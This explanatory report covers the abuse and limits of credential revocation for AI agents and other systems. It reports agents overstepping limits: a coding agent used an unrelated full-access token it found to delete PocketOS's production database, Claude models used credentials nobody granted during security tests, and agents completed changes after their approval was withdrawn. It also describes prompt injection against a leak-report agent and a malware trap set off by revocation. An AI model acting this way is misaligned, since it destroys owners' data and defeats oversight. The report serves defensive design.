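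The certificates used RSA, in which the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes. The private key file normally contains N and both primes. Böck made a fake file by copying N from the real certificate and taking the secret numbers from an unrelated key. With tiny numbers, the certificate might show N = 33, whose factors are 3 and 11, while the fake file lists 33 with 5 and 7. An authority that compares only N will accept the fake, but one that also multiplies 5 by 7 will get 35 and reject it. The authority can also test the supposed private key by signing a random message with it and checking the signature with the certificate's public key.

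Böck posted the fake keys on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and reported them along with ten real leaked keys from the site to make the reports look less suspicious. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the fake key it received. Symantec revoked every certificate in the report it received, including Böck's. The test harmed nobody, but the same trick would probably have worked against a stranger's website, because anyone can read N from a public certificate.

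Symantec's mistake was common. Böck found that most online instructions for matching a key to a certificate, including Comodo's, compared only the public parts. A function in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had the same weakness, which its manual listed as a known bug.

Symantec also explained the revocation badly. It first emailed the domain's owner that it couldn't process the order, then sent another email about a "cancellation request". When Böck, as the owner, asked for the reason, Symantec answered that the key had been compromised, although he had already warned it under another name that the key was faulty. According to Lifehacker Australia, Symantec then corrected its check and promised to communicate more clearly with owners.

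This forgery wouldn't work against an ordinary API key, because the issuer looks up the whole secret in its own records and an attacker can't make a convincing fake from public information. It remains a risk for agents that prove their identity with certificates.

### 23,000 real keys

Carefully checking keys doesn't prevent abuse when the keys are real. In February 2018, the certificate reseller Trustico asked the certificate authority DigiCert to revoke all of the roughly 50,000 certificates Trustico's customers had ordered. DigiCert had recently taken over Symantec's certificate business, and the partnership between DigiCert and Trustico was ending.

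*How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (Rowley, 2018) is DigiCert's account, posted to a public mailing list. DigiCert normally let resellers revoke certificates for their customers, but it treated this request as high risk because of its size and the claim that the keys were compromised. It asked for either the owners' approval or proof of the compromise. On 27 February, Trustico sent DigiCert about 23,000 of its customers' private keys by email. DigiCert confirmed that the keys matched the certificates and announced the next day that it would revoke those certificates. In its public statement, DigiCert (2018) argued that the 24-hour rule required it to do so once it had received the email. It refused to revoke the other certificates without proof.

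Trustico disputed this. Its representative, Zane Lucas, replied on the mailing list that nobody had compromised any keys, and that Trustico's concern was how Symantec had managed its account. TechTarget quotes Trustico as saying it sent the keys because DigiCert asked for them. Rowley wrote that DigiCert had asked for proof of compromise, which Trustico may have understood as a request for the keys.

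Trustico's motive is also unclear. Lucas cited security concerns and Google's plan to stop trusting Symantec certificates in Chrome. One customer suspected a commercial motive, because Trustico was offering vouchers for another authority's certificates. DigiCert had declined a plain request to revoke the 23,000 certificates, but Trustico then got them revoked by sending an email. Lucas admitted that the system meant to replace customers' certificates automatically had failed that day.

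### What possession of a key proves

A valid key proves only that the sender has it, not that they lacked the right to it or speak for its owner. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out on the mailing list that hosting companies legitimately hold their customers' private keys, and asked whether Trustico's copies really counted as compromised. Alex Gaynor, another participant, answered that Trustico had compromised the keys by emailing them to DigiCert, since the customers had presumably not authorised that.

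Trustico could have safely proved that it held the keys by signing a statement with each one. Anyone could have checked the signatures without seeing the keys. DigiCert would still have had to decide whether Trustico was allowed to hold them.

Requiring the private key can also block a legitimate revocation request. In Rowley's discussion, Ryan Sleevi described a certificate for google.tg that a stranger had obtained from the authority Let's Encrypt, apparently after an attack on the registry for Togo's domains. Google got the domain back but had no copy of the stranger's private key, and its servers didn't support Let's Encrypt's usual tests of domain control. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificate after looking at other evidence and consulting third parties, which a rule accepting only the key would not have allowed.

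### Stopping a fleet with one report

Someone who steals an agent's API key can often get it revoked too. Ory's Talos accepts a revocation from anyone with the full key, and the proposed Open Revocable Key Standard would extend this rule to other issuers. Even without such a service, the thief can post the key in a public GitHub repository. If the issuer has joined GitHub's partner programme and revokes leaked keys automatically, the key will soon stop working.

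The damage depends on how many agents share the key. If 200 agents use one key and the operator needs 30 minutes to replace it, the operator loses 100 agent-hours from a single report. If each agent has its own key, the operator loses only half an agent-hour. The attacker can also choose the worst moment, such as the hour before a company's payroll is due.

The usual reply is that a key that a stranger has obtained should be revoked anyway. This is right for a key on a public page, because the next person to find it may do something worse than revoke it. The issuer should disable it even if the report was malicious, and the owner would have had to replace it regardless.

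But the reply understates the harm when a key permits very little. A thief can do almost nothing with a key that only searches public documents, but revoking it could stop every agent that needs the search service. The reply also understates the harm when the holder is a service the agent uses. An agent sends its bearer token to each service it calls, so if possession alone were enough to revoke a token, any of those services could cut off the agent's access. The OAuth revocation procedure avoids this by also requiring the application to identify itself.

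### A trap set off by revocation

On 11 May 2026 attackers used revocation as a threat. Their first target was TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that they ran their own code on the project's build server and took a short-lived publishing token from its memory. The malware spread using credentials it stole, and by the end of the day Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

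The malware searched more than 100 places on an infected computer for credentials, including the settings of AI coding tools. It could also install a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether GitHub still accepted a stolen token. If GitHub rejected the token, the program would delete the user's home directory. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours.

Not every victim received this trap. The malware's source code appeared on GitHub on 12 May, and Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analysed it. The code installed the trap only when the malware sent stolen data out through GitHub, its fallback route, and the token's owner belonged to no GitHub organisation. Many company developers belong to one, so the trap may have been much rarer than the infection, though responders could not have known this on the first day.

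The attackers also advertised the trap so that it would deter victims from revoking the token. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malware published the stolen token in an encoded form, with a message warning that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) instead reports that the warning was in the description of a new npm token, and advises victims to isolate the machine before revoking npm tokens. Most accounts say the trap monitors a GitHub token, but a victim who can't tell which token it monitors has good reason to isolate the machine before revoking either.

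Because the token was public, a stranger could have set off the trap. If a well-meaning researcher had decoded the token and reported it to GitHub, the owner could have lost their files within a minute of the revocation. Letting the token expire would presumably have had the same effect, since GitHub also refuses expired tokens.

Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* describes a similar trap in an earlier version of the malware, which tried to delete the user's files if it couldn't sign in to GitHub or obtain tokens. The revocation trap spread after the source code became public. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, found it in an August attack on the keyv and cacheable packages, where it would run whatever command the attacker had supplied, so responders couldn't know what revocation would do. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake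 npm*, reports that it appeared again in October in a malicious version of Tensorlake.

None of these accounts describes a computer whose files the trap deleted. The software company Infinum says in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a report on its own response, that it found no infected machines. Tox states in the newsletter article *Mini Shai-Hulud* that the delete command in the first version failed on modern Linux and that the security company Wiz noticed a corrected version within a day. This account is second-hand and somewhat doubtful, because the Linux safeguard it seems to refer to protects the system's top directory, not a user's home directory. The code was clearly meant to delete files, but there is no good evidence of how often it did.

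### Isolate first, then revoke

Marinho recommends this order for a machine that may contain the trap:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running, since its memory may contain evidence.
2. Copy the trap's files without running them. They record when it started, which helps to date the theft.
3. Remove the trap and anything else the malware installed. Rebuild build servers completely.
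4. Revoke and replace every credential the malware could have read, starting with the npm token, so that the malware can't spread further.
5. Check what the thief did with the credentials in the meantime.

Disconnecting the machine does not set off this version of the trap, because the trap needs a refusal from GitHub and a disconnected machine receives no reply. The earlier malware that Kroll describes reacted to a failure to sign in, so a lost connection might have set it off. The operator also has to disconnect every infected machine that watches the same token before revoking it, because revocation would set off the trap on any that were still online.

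Infinum therefore first told all its engineers not to revoke anything. It then scanned every company device from a central system instead of asking people to check their own, since one engineer revoking a token on instinct could have set off the trap. Software that automatically revokes leaked tokens could also set off such a trap, because it usually can't tell whether one is monitoring the token.

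### What the delay costs

The thief can keep using the token while the operator isolates the machine. After the same attack, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, rotated the credentials it believed the malware had taken on 11 May, but it missed one, which stayed valid. The times below come from its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

| Event | Hours after the malware ran |
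|---|---|
| Thief makes a first malicious change | 60 |
| Thief starts copying repositories | 66 |
| Extortion demand appears | 98 |
| Grafana Labs confirms the intrusion | 118 |
| Grafana Labs disables all credentials it knows are affected | 120 |

The thief copied all of Grafana Labs' repositories, including private ones, and demanded a ransom, which the company didn't pay. The company found no sign that the thief had entered customers' production systems.

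This was an oversight, not a deliberate delay. The thief didn't use the credential for two and a half days, so an hour spent isolating machines would have made no difference. But an operator can't count on having that much time. In the ARTEX theft that Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for a secret to taking data in five minutes.

A rough calculation can help the operator decide whether to isolate the machine before revoking the token. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a trap that would destroy $5,000 worth of files, and a 5 per cent chance each hour that the thief does $100,000 of damage with the token. Revoking immediately has an expected cost of $500, while waiting has an expected cost of $5,000 an hour, so isolating the machine first is worthwhile only if it takes less than six minutes. If backups reduce the loss from the trap to $500, the limit falls to 36 seconds,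 and the operator should usually revoke at once.

These numbers are invented, but they show why "never revoke first" would be a bad general rule. An operator who can remotely disconnect a company laptop in a minute should do that before revoking the token. But if the laptop belongs to a contractor nobody can reach, and the token can publish software to millions of users, waiting to revoke it is probably worse than losing the contractor's files.

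An issuer might avoid this choice by quarantining a token, which would remove its useful permissions but still let it pass a basic validity check. The trap in the May attack checked only whether the token was refused, so a quarantine probably wouldn't have triggered it. Later malware could also test the token's permissions.

### Revocation as cover

A thief can also use revocation to make an incident look finished. API Evangelist (2026) lists what a hijacked session may have created before anyone revokes it, including new API keys, scheduled exports and an extra administrator. A thief with such a session could create a second key and deliberately leak the first. The owner would receive a report, revoke the leaked key and perhaps close the case, while the thief continued with the second. To prevent this, the owner has to review everything the leaked key created, even if the key was public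 for only a minute.

An attacker could instead revoke the credential of the program that collects logs from a company's agents. The agents would keep working, but nobody would see what they did. If the agents were set to stop whenever monitoring fails, an attacker could stop the whole fleet by revoking that one credential, which is the same weakness as in a gateway that fails closed. For low-risk agents, immediately alerting a person may be enough.

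Vague notices make this kind of attack easier. An owner who receives only emails about a failed order and a "cancellation request", as in Böck's test, may mistake a hostile revocation for a billing problem. A useful notice would include who or what requested the revocation, when, and on what evidence.

### Insiders and agents with administrative rights

An administrator can cause an outage without false evidence. Trustico is the closest documented example, because DigiCert normally allowed partners like Trustico to revoke their customers' certificates freely. An outsider may also gain an administrator's powers through a software flaw. The Hacker News' *Symantec API Flaws reportedly let attackers steal Private SSL Keys and Certificates* (2017) describes a researcher's claim that weaknesses in Symantec's reseller system could let a stranger revoke or reissue other people's certificates. Neither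 case involved a rogue employee or an AI agent, so the risk they pose has to be judged by the powers they hold.

An agent that manages credentials for 200 other agents, each with three keys, could revoke all 600 keys in two minutes at five requests a second. If it can also create keys, it could give an attacker a new one and lock out the security team. Kill-switch products put the same power in one console.

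An attacker may not need to break into an agent that handles leak reports. The agent has to read text from strangers, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to tell it that every key in the company has leaked. Microsoft advises against this combination of untrusted input, secrets and power to make changes. It would be safer to let the agent sort the reports and have a simple program without a language model check each key and disable it. The company should also keep an emergency administrator account that no agent can revoke.

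### Defences and how much they slow revocation

The delays in this table are estimates for a well-run system.

| Defence | What it limits | Delay to a genuine revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the key | Forged evidence | Under a second |
| Quarantine first | Outages from false reports | Little for the blocked actions, but the rest continue until someone decides |
| Limit the rate of revocations | Mass outages | None for one key, possibly days for thousands |
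| Ask the owner first | Revocations the owner doesn't want | Hours or days |
| Notify the owner at the same time | Hidden revocations | None |
| Require a second person for mass revocation | A single insider or hijacked agent | Minutes if somebody is on call, otherwise hours |
| Prepare a way to restore service | The length of the outage | None |

Every issuer should check the key, because doing so takes almost no effort. The check stops a forger like Böck, but not a thief with the real key or a reseller like Trustico.

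Quarantine limits the harm from a false report only if the agent rarely needs the blocked actions. AWS's quarantine policy, for example, would stop an agent that calls models through Bedrock almost as completely as revocation would.

A rate limit can conflict with a duty to act quickly. At 1,000 certificates an hour, DigiCert would have needed 23 hours to revoke the 23,000 whose keys it had received, just inside the 24-hour deadline. All 50,000 would have taken 50 hours. It makes more sense to apply the limit only to requests without proof, or to use it to trigger human review. DigiCert in effect did both, looking more closely because of the number of certificates and then revoking only those whose keys it had checked.

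Asking owners for permission is the slowest defence and often the least reliable, because many never answer. A thief may also control the owner's account. An issuer that waits for an answer should set a short deadline and revoke the key if it hears nothing. Sleevi also objected in the Trustico discussion that an issuer may have its own reasons not to revoke. Requiring a lot of evidence from the person reporting a leak gives such an issuer an excuse to do nothing.

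Separate authority for mass actions works best when the threshold depends on how much damage an action could do, not only on how many keys it affects. One key shared by 200 agents should have the same protection as 200 separate keys. One person on duty could still be allowed to suspend everything for, say, 15 minutes while a second person decides whether to make the suspension permanent. This keeps the first response fast and limits what a rogue employee can do alone, as long as the same person can't keep renewing the suspension.

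Restoring service is the only defence that also helps when the revocation was justified. If the report was false, the issuer can turn the old key back on. If the sender really had the key, the owner needs a new one, and the issuer should be suspicious of any request to reactivate the old one, because it may come from the thief. Sleevi advised website operators to automate certificate replacement and to be able to get certificates from more than one authority. An agent's operator can similarly keep a spare key ready for each important service, which could shorten an outage from half an hour to a few seconds. The spare has to be stored on a different system, or malware that copies the first key will probably copy the spare too.

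## What faster revocation cannot prevent

Revocation can prevent only harm that has not happened yet, so the value of doing it faster depends on how the harm builds up. Faster revocation helps against a thief who is using a stolen credential to run up a bill, because the damage grows a little every minute, but an agent that deletes a database may do all its damage with one request.

### A model of harm before cut-off

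A rough estimate of the harm is:

harm = r × T × h, up to a maximum of L

Here r is the number of harmful actions per minute, T is the exposure window in minutes, h is the harm each action does, and L is the most harm the credential's permissions allow. Faster revocation reduces only T.

Suppose a thief with a stolen model API key sends 100 requests a minute at 20 cents each, and the account has a spending limit of $10,000. Revoking the key a minute sooner saves $20, but only until the thief reaches the limit after 500 minutes. An operator who cuts the time between theft and revocation from three days to one day therefore saves no money.

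Suppose an agent starts to misbehave and, one second later, deletes a $200,000 database that has no backup. That single action causes the maximum loss, so revocation would help only if it took effect within that second.

| Exposure window | Cost of the stolen key | Cost of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | $13 | $200,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,200 | $200,000 |
| 461 minutes | $9,220 | $200,000 |
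| 3 days | $10,000 | $200,000 |

All these amounts are invented. The 40 seconds are the limit for heartbeat credentials, and the 461 minutes come from the example in the first section.

In some cases, faster revocation can prevent only part of the damage. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At a steady rate, stopping the agent 40 seconds after the first deletion would have saved about 29,000 files, while a person who took two minutes to react would have saved none.

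### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

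PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do much more. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest level available. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

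The narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes them as limited to one workspace, project or environment, so a token for changing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. PocketOS needed a token that permitted only changes to domains.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for a person, but by then revoking the token could only have prevented further damage.

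The volume's backups seemed to have disappeared with it, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, customers arrived at rental companies that couldn't see their bookings. Crane helped the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data.

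Railway recovered the data by Sunday. Good Morning America reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they had been in touch. By then, PocketOS had been without the data for much of the weekend. Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back, and that the deletion had made existing backups look unavailable.

Other owners were less fortunate. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before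 release*, the agent had access to the production server and the show can't air, which suggests nobody had a usable copy. The owners' losses seem to have depended much more on their backups than on how quickly anyone stopped the agents.

### Harm that continues after revocation

Revoking a credential cannot recover data the agent has already copied. If an agent makes five requests a second and receives 100 customer records each time, it can copy 20,000 records in the 40 seconds before revocation takes effect. That may be a small company's entire customer list. If the service allows only 600 records a minute, the agent gets 400 in the same time. Revocation then protects most of the list, so a rate limit can make fast revocation much more useful.

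Keys and accounts that a thief created before the revocation also keep working, and the thief may have used those to create more.

Revoking an agent's credential doesn't stop code the agent has already deployed. If a coding agent adds a faulty payment rule and deploys it, the program will keep applying that rule under its own identity after the operator revokes the agent's repository token. The operator has to restore the earlier version and correct the payments. If the code was part of a public package, everyone who installed it may also have to clean up their machines.

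An operator also can't revoke access it never granted. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude models that had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. In some cases the models used accounts or credentials that nobody had given them, so cancelling the test's own credentials might not have cut off that access.

### Limits on permissions, spending and use

Giving the credential fewer permissions is the most direct way to reduce the harm from a single action. This lowers L regardless of the exposure window. A token that can only change domains can still take a website offline, but it can't delete a database.

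It is hard to know in advance what an agent will need, and South notes that approving a flexible agent's permissions beforehand conflicts with giving it as few as possible. If the agent asks a person each time instead, users who face thousands of requests may start to approve them by reflex. An operator could require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo. Crane wants these actions to need a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message.

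A spending cap also lowers L. With a daily cap of $500, the thief who spends $20 a minute has to stop after 25 minutes. But the cap will also stop the real agent on days when it needs $800. A separate cap for each key is better than one for the whole account, because a thief who uses up a shared cap stops every agent. The provider also has to count spending promptly. If it updates the total only every ten minutes, the thief could exceed the cap by $200.

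South proposes credentials that work only a fixed number of times. Such a limit helps when an agent might send hundreds of unwanted messages, but an agent can delete a database in one use. An operator could therefore leave deletion out of the agent's ordinary credential and issue a single-use credential for each approved deletion. Services that accept fixed-use credentials have to keep a shared count of uses, so checking a self-contained token's signature isn't enough.

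### Deletion that can be undone

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API to hold deleted data for 48 hours before destroying it. Its website already did this, but the agent had used the API. In the model, the delay lowers h because a wrong deletion now causes an interruption instead of a permanent loss.

Delaying permanent deletion helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. With a 48-hour delay, if an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the owner has until 17:00 on Sunday to recover it, so a company where nobody checks at weekends could still lose its data. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites records instead of deleting them. To recover overwritten records, the owner needs earlier versions or separate backups, and should test that these can be restored.

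Holding deleted data for a grace period can interfere with ordinary work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a post on Railway's support forum, a user couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. Railway answered that users couldn't force the deletion. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), its support bot told another customer that even staff couldn't shorten the delay. This is inconvenient but justified, because a hijacked agent could use any shortcut available to its owner.

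Software makers can also remove dangerous commands. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma, which makes database tools, left the reset command out of version 8. This prevents one common accident, but an agent with the database password could still delete the data in another way.

### Permissions that end with the subtask

PocketOS's token stayed in a file where an agent could find it, even when no one was using the token to change domains. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a similar problem within a single coding task. An agent may need permission to edit a second file for only a few minutes, but it usually keeps that permission until the task ends.

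Santos-Grueiro's program, Portico, gives a coding agent a small set of permissions at the start. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent can edit the main file and run its tests. It also needs a second file, which the task's rules allow it to request.
2. Portico gives it a temporary reference, called a handle, for reading or changing that file.
3. When the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of options.
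4. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico refuses the request before anything happens.

The permission ends when the subtask does, so revocation doesn't depend on anyone detecting misuse. The agent may retain the file's name, but the name doesn't give it access.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. In every run, the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, which Portico refused and the other version allowed. In six further tests, the agent tried to write to a file after its permission should have ended. Portico blocked all six writes, and the other version allowed them. These differences follow from the design, so it is more informative that Portico still completed every run.

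| Permissions | Success in 185 coding runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 97 per cent |
| Portico, with temporary permissions | 87 per cent |
| Portico's starting permissions only | 21 per cent |

The last row shows how badly narrow permissions can work if an agent cannot extend them. Temporary permissions recovered most of the loss. The fixed list scored higher, but its score includes some runs that broke the task's rules. About 8 per cent of its runs did so, compared with none under Portico.

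In additional tests on real projects, agents completed all 42 tasks when Portico never withdrew permissions, but only 31 when it did. Some tasks failed because a permission ended too early or the rules gave no way to renew it, and others because the model didn't ask for it again. The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might fail fewer tasks. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people need to write the rules for each task, which could burden many companies more than the failed tasks do.

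### A fresh check at the moment of effect

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing an action, and carry it out after someone has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service check the approval again at the last moment. It would let the action take effect only if:

- the approval is still in force and names this exact action;
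- the facts it relied on, such as the version of a file, have not changed;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
- the request has the approved target and content;
- the part of the task that sent the request has not been cancelled.

The same approval has to pass every test. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a customer's record and is still in force, while another covers version 8, the current version, but has been withdrawn. A careless check could take "still in force" from the first and "current version" from the second, and so allow a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves.

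The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, somebody could withdraw the approval after the check but before the change, and the change would still go through.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws in three agent products that show why such checks matter. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

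Santos-Grueiro then tested five models on tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The models had instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed an unauthorised change on a service that lacked the final check.

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
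|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's API refused some of the requests. Being able to look up the status helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 34 of its 36 runs, but it helped less with models that seldom did. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. A notice can arrive after the agent has sent its request, which explains most of Qwen's failures in the notice column. Only the service can stop a request that has already been sent. With the final check, no unauthorised changes went through, as the design guarantees.

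In a separate coding test, the three stronger models fixed a program and tried to publish it after losing their approval to do so. A service that checked only the program's version published all 12 changes, while a service that also checked for approval published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the approval check, the agent then published to a staging site that it had separate approval to use. The instructions had suggested this alternative, so the test doesn't show that agents would find an alternative on their own.

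The final check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. Its larger drawback is that it can refuse useful work. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, the first change created a new version and invalidated the other 15 approvals. Those workers would need new approvals to try again. An approval tied to the whole record also became invalid when somebody changed a part the agent had not read.

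The check can leave a short exposure window if one service grants approvals and another makes the changes. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a single-use reservation, which can remain valid after somebody withdraws the approval. If reservations last ten seconds, a change could go through almost ten seconds after the withdrawal. Shorter reservations reduce this risk but cause more legitimate requests to expire.

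A check of this kind at Railway could have blocked the PocketOS deletion, because nobody had approved deleting that volume. It would not have helped if Railway had treated possession of the token as approval, or if a person had approved the wrong deletion. It also cannot block an action that bypasses the service making the check.

### When faster revocation is the better investment

These limits also change the value of faster revocation. Suppose the owner of the stolen model key caps spending at $3,000, because the real agent needs almost that much on its busiest days. The thief reaches the cap in 150 minutes. Halving the detection time in the first section's example shortens the window from 461 minutes to 281, which would save $3,600 without the cap but saves nothing with it, because the thief reaches $3,000 in either case. Cutting the window to 40 minutes would still save $2,200.

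An operator that responds slowly should therefore usually set a cap first. Faster revocation is the better choice when the agent needs a high cap, or when its harmful actions are hard to tell from its normal ones. For example, an agent that sends refunds all day needs permission to send money. If someone hijacks it, each minute before revocation may mean more false refunds, even if each refund is small.

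Fast revocation can also prevent an irreversible action if the warning comes before the action. Suppose a thief steals a key that allows its holder to delete the $200,000 database, and the thief is equally likely to delete it at any time in the next 24 hours.

| Exposure window | Chance of deletion before revocation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 461 minutes | 32 per cent | $64,000 |
| 281 minutes | 20 per cent | $39,000 |
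| 10 minutes | 0.7 per cent | $1,400 |

These odds are invented and probably too favourable, since an attack agent has taken data within five minutes of starting to search for a secret. Still, a report of a leaked key gives the owner some chance to act before the thief does. When an operator's own agent deletes a database, the deletion may be the first sign of a problem, so narrower permissions and a tested backup are likely to limit the damage more than a faster kill switch.
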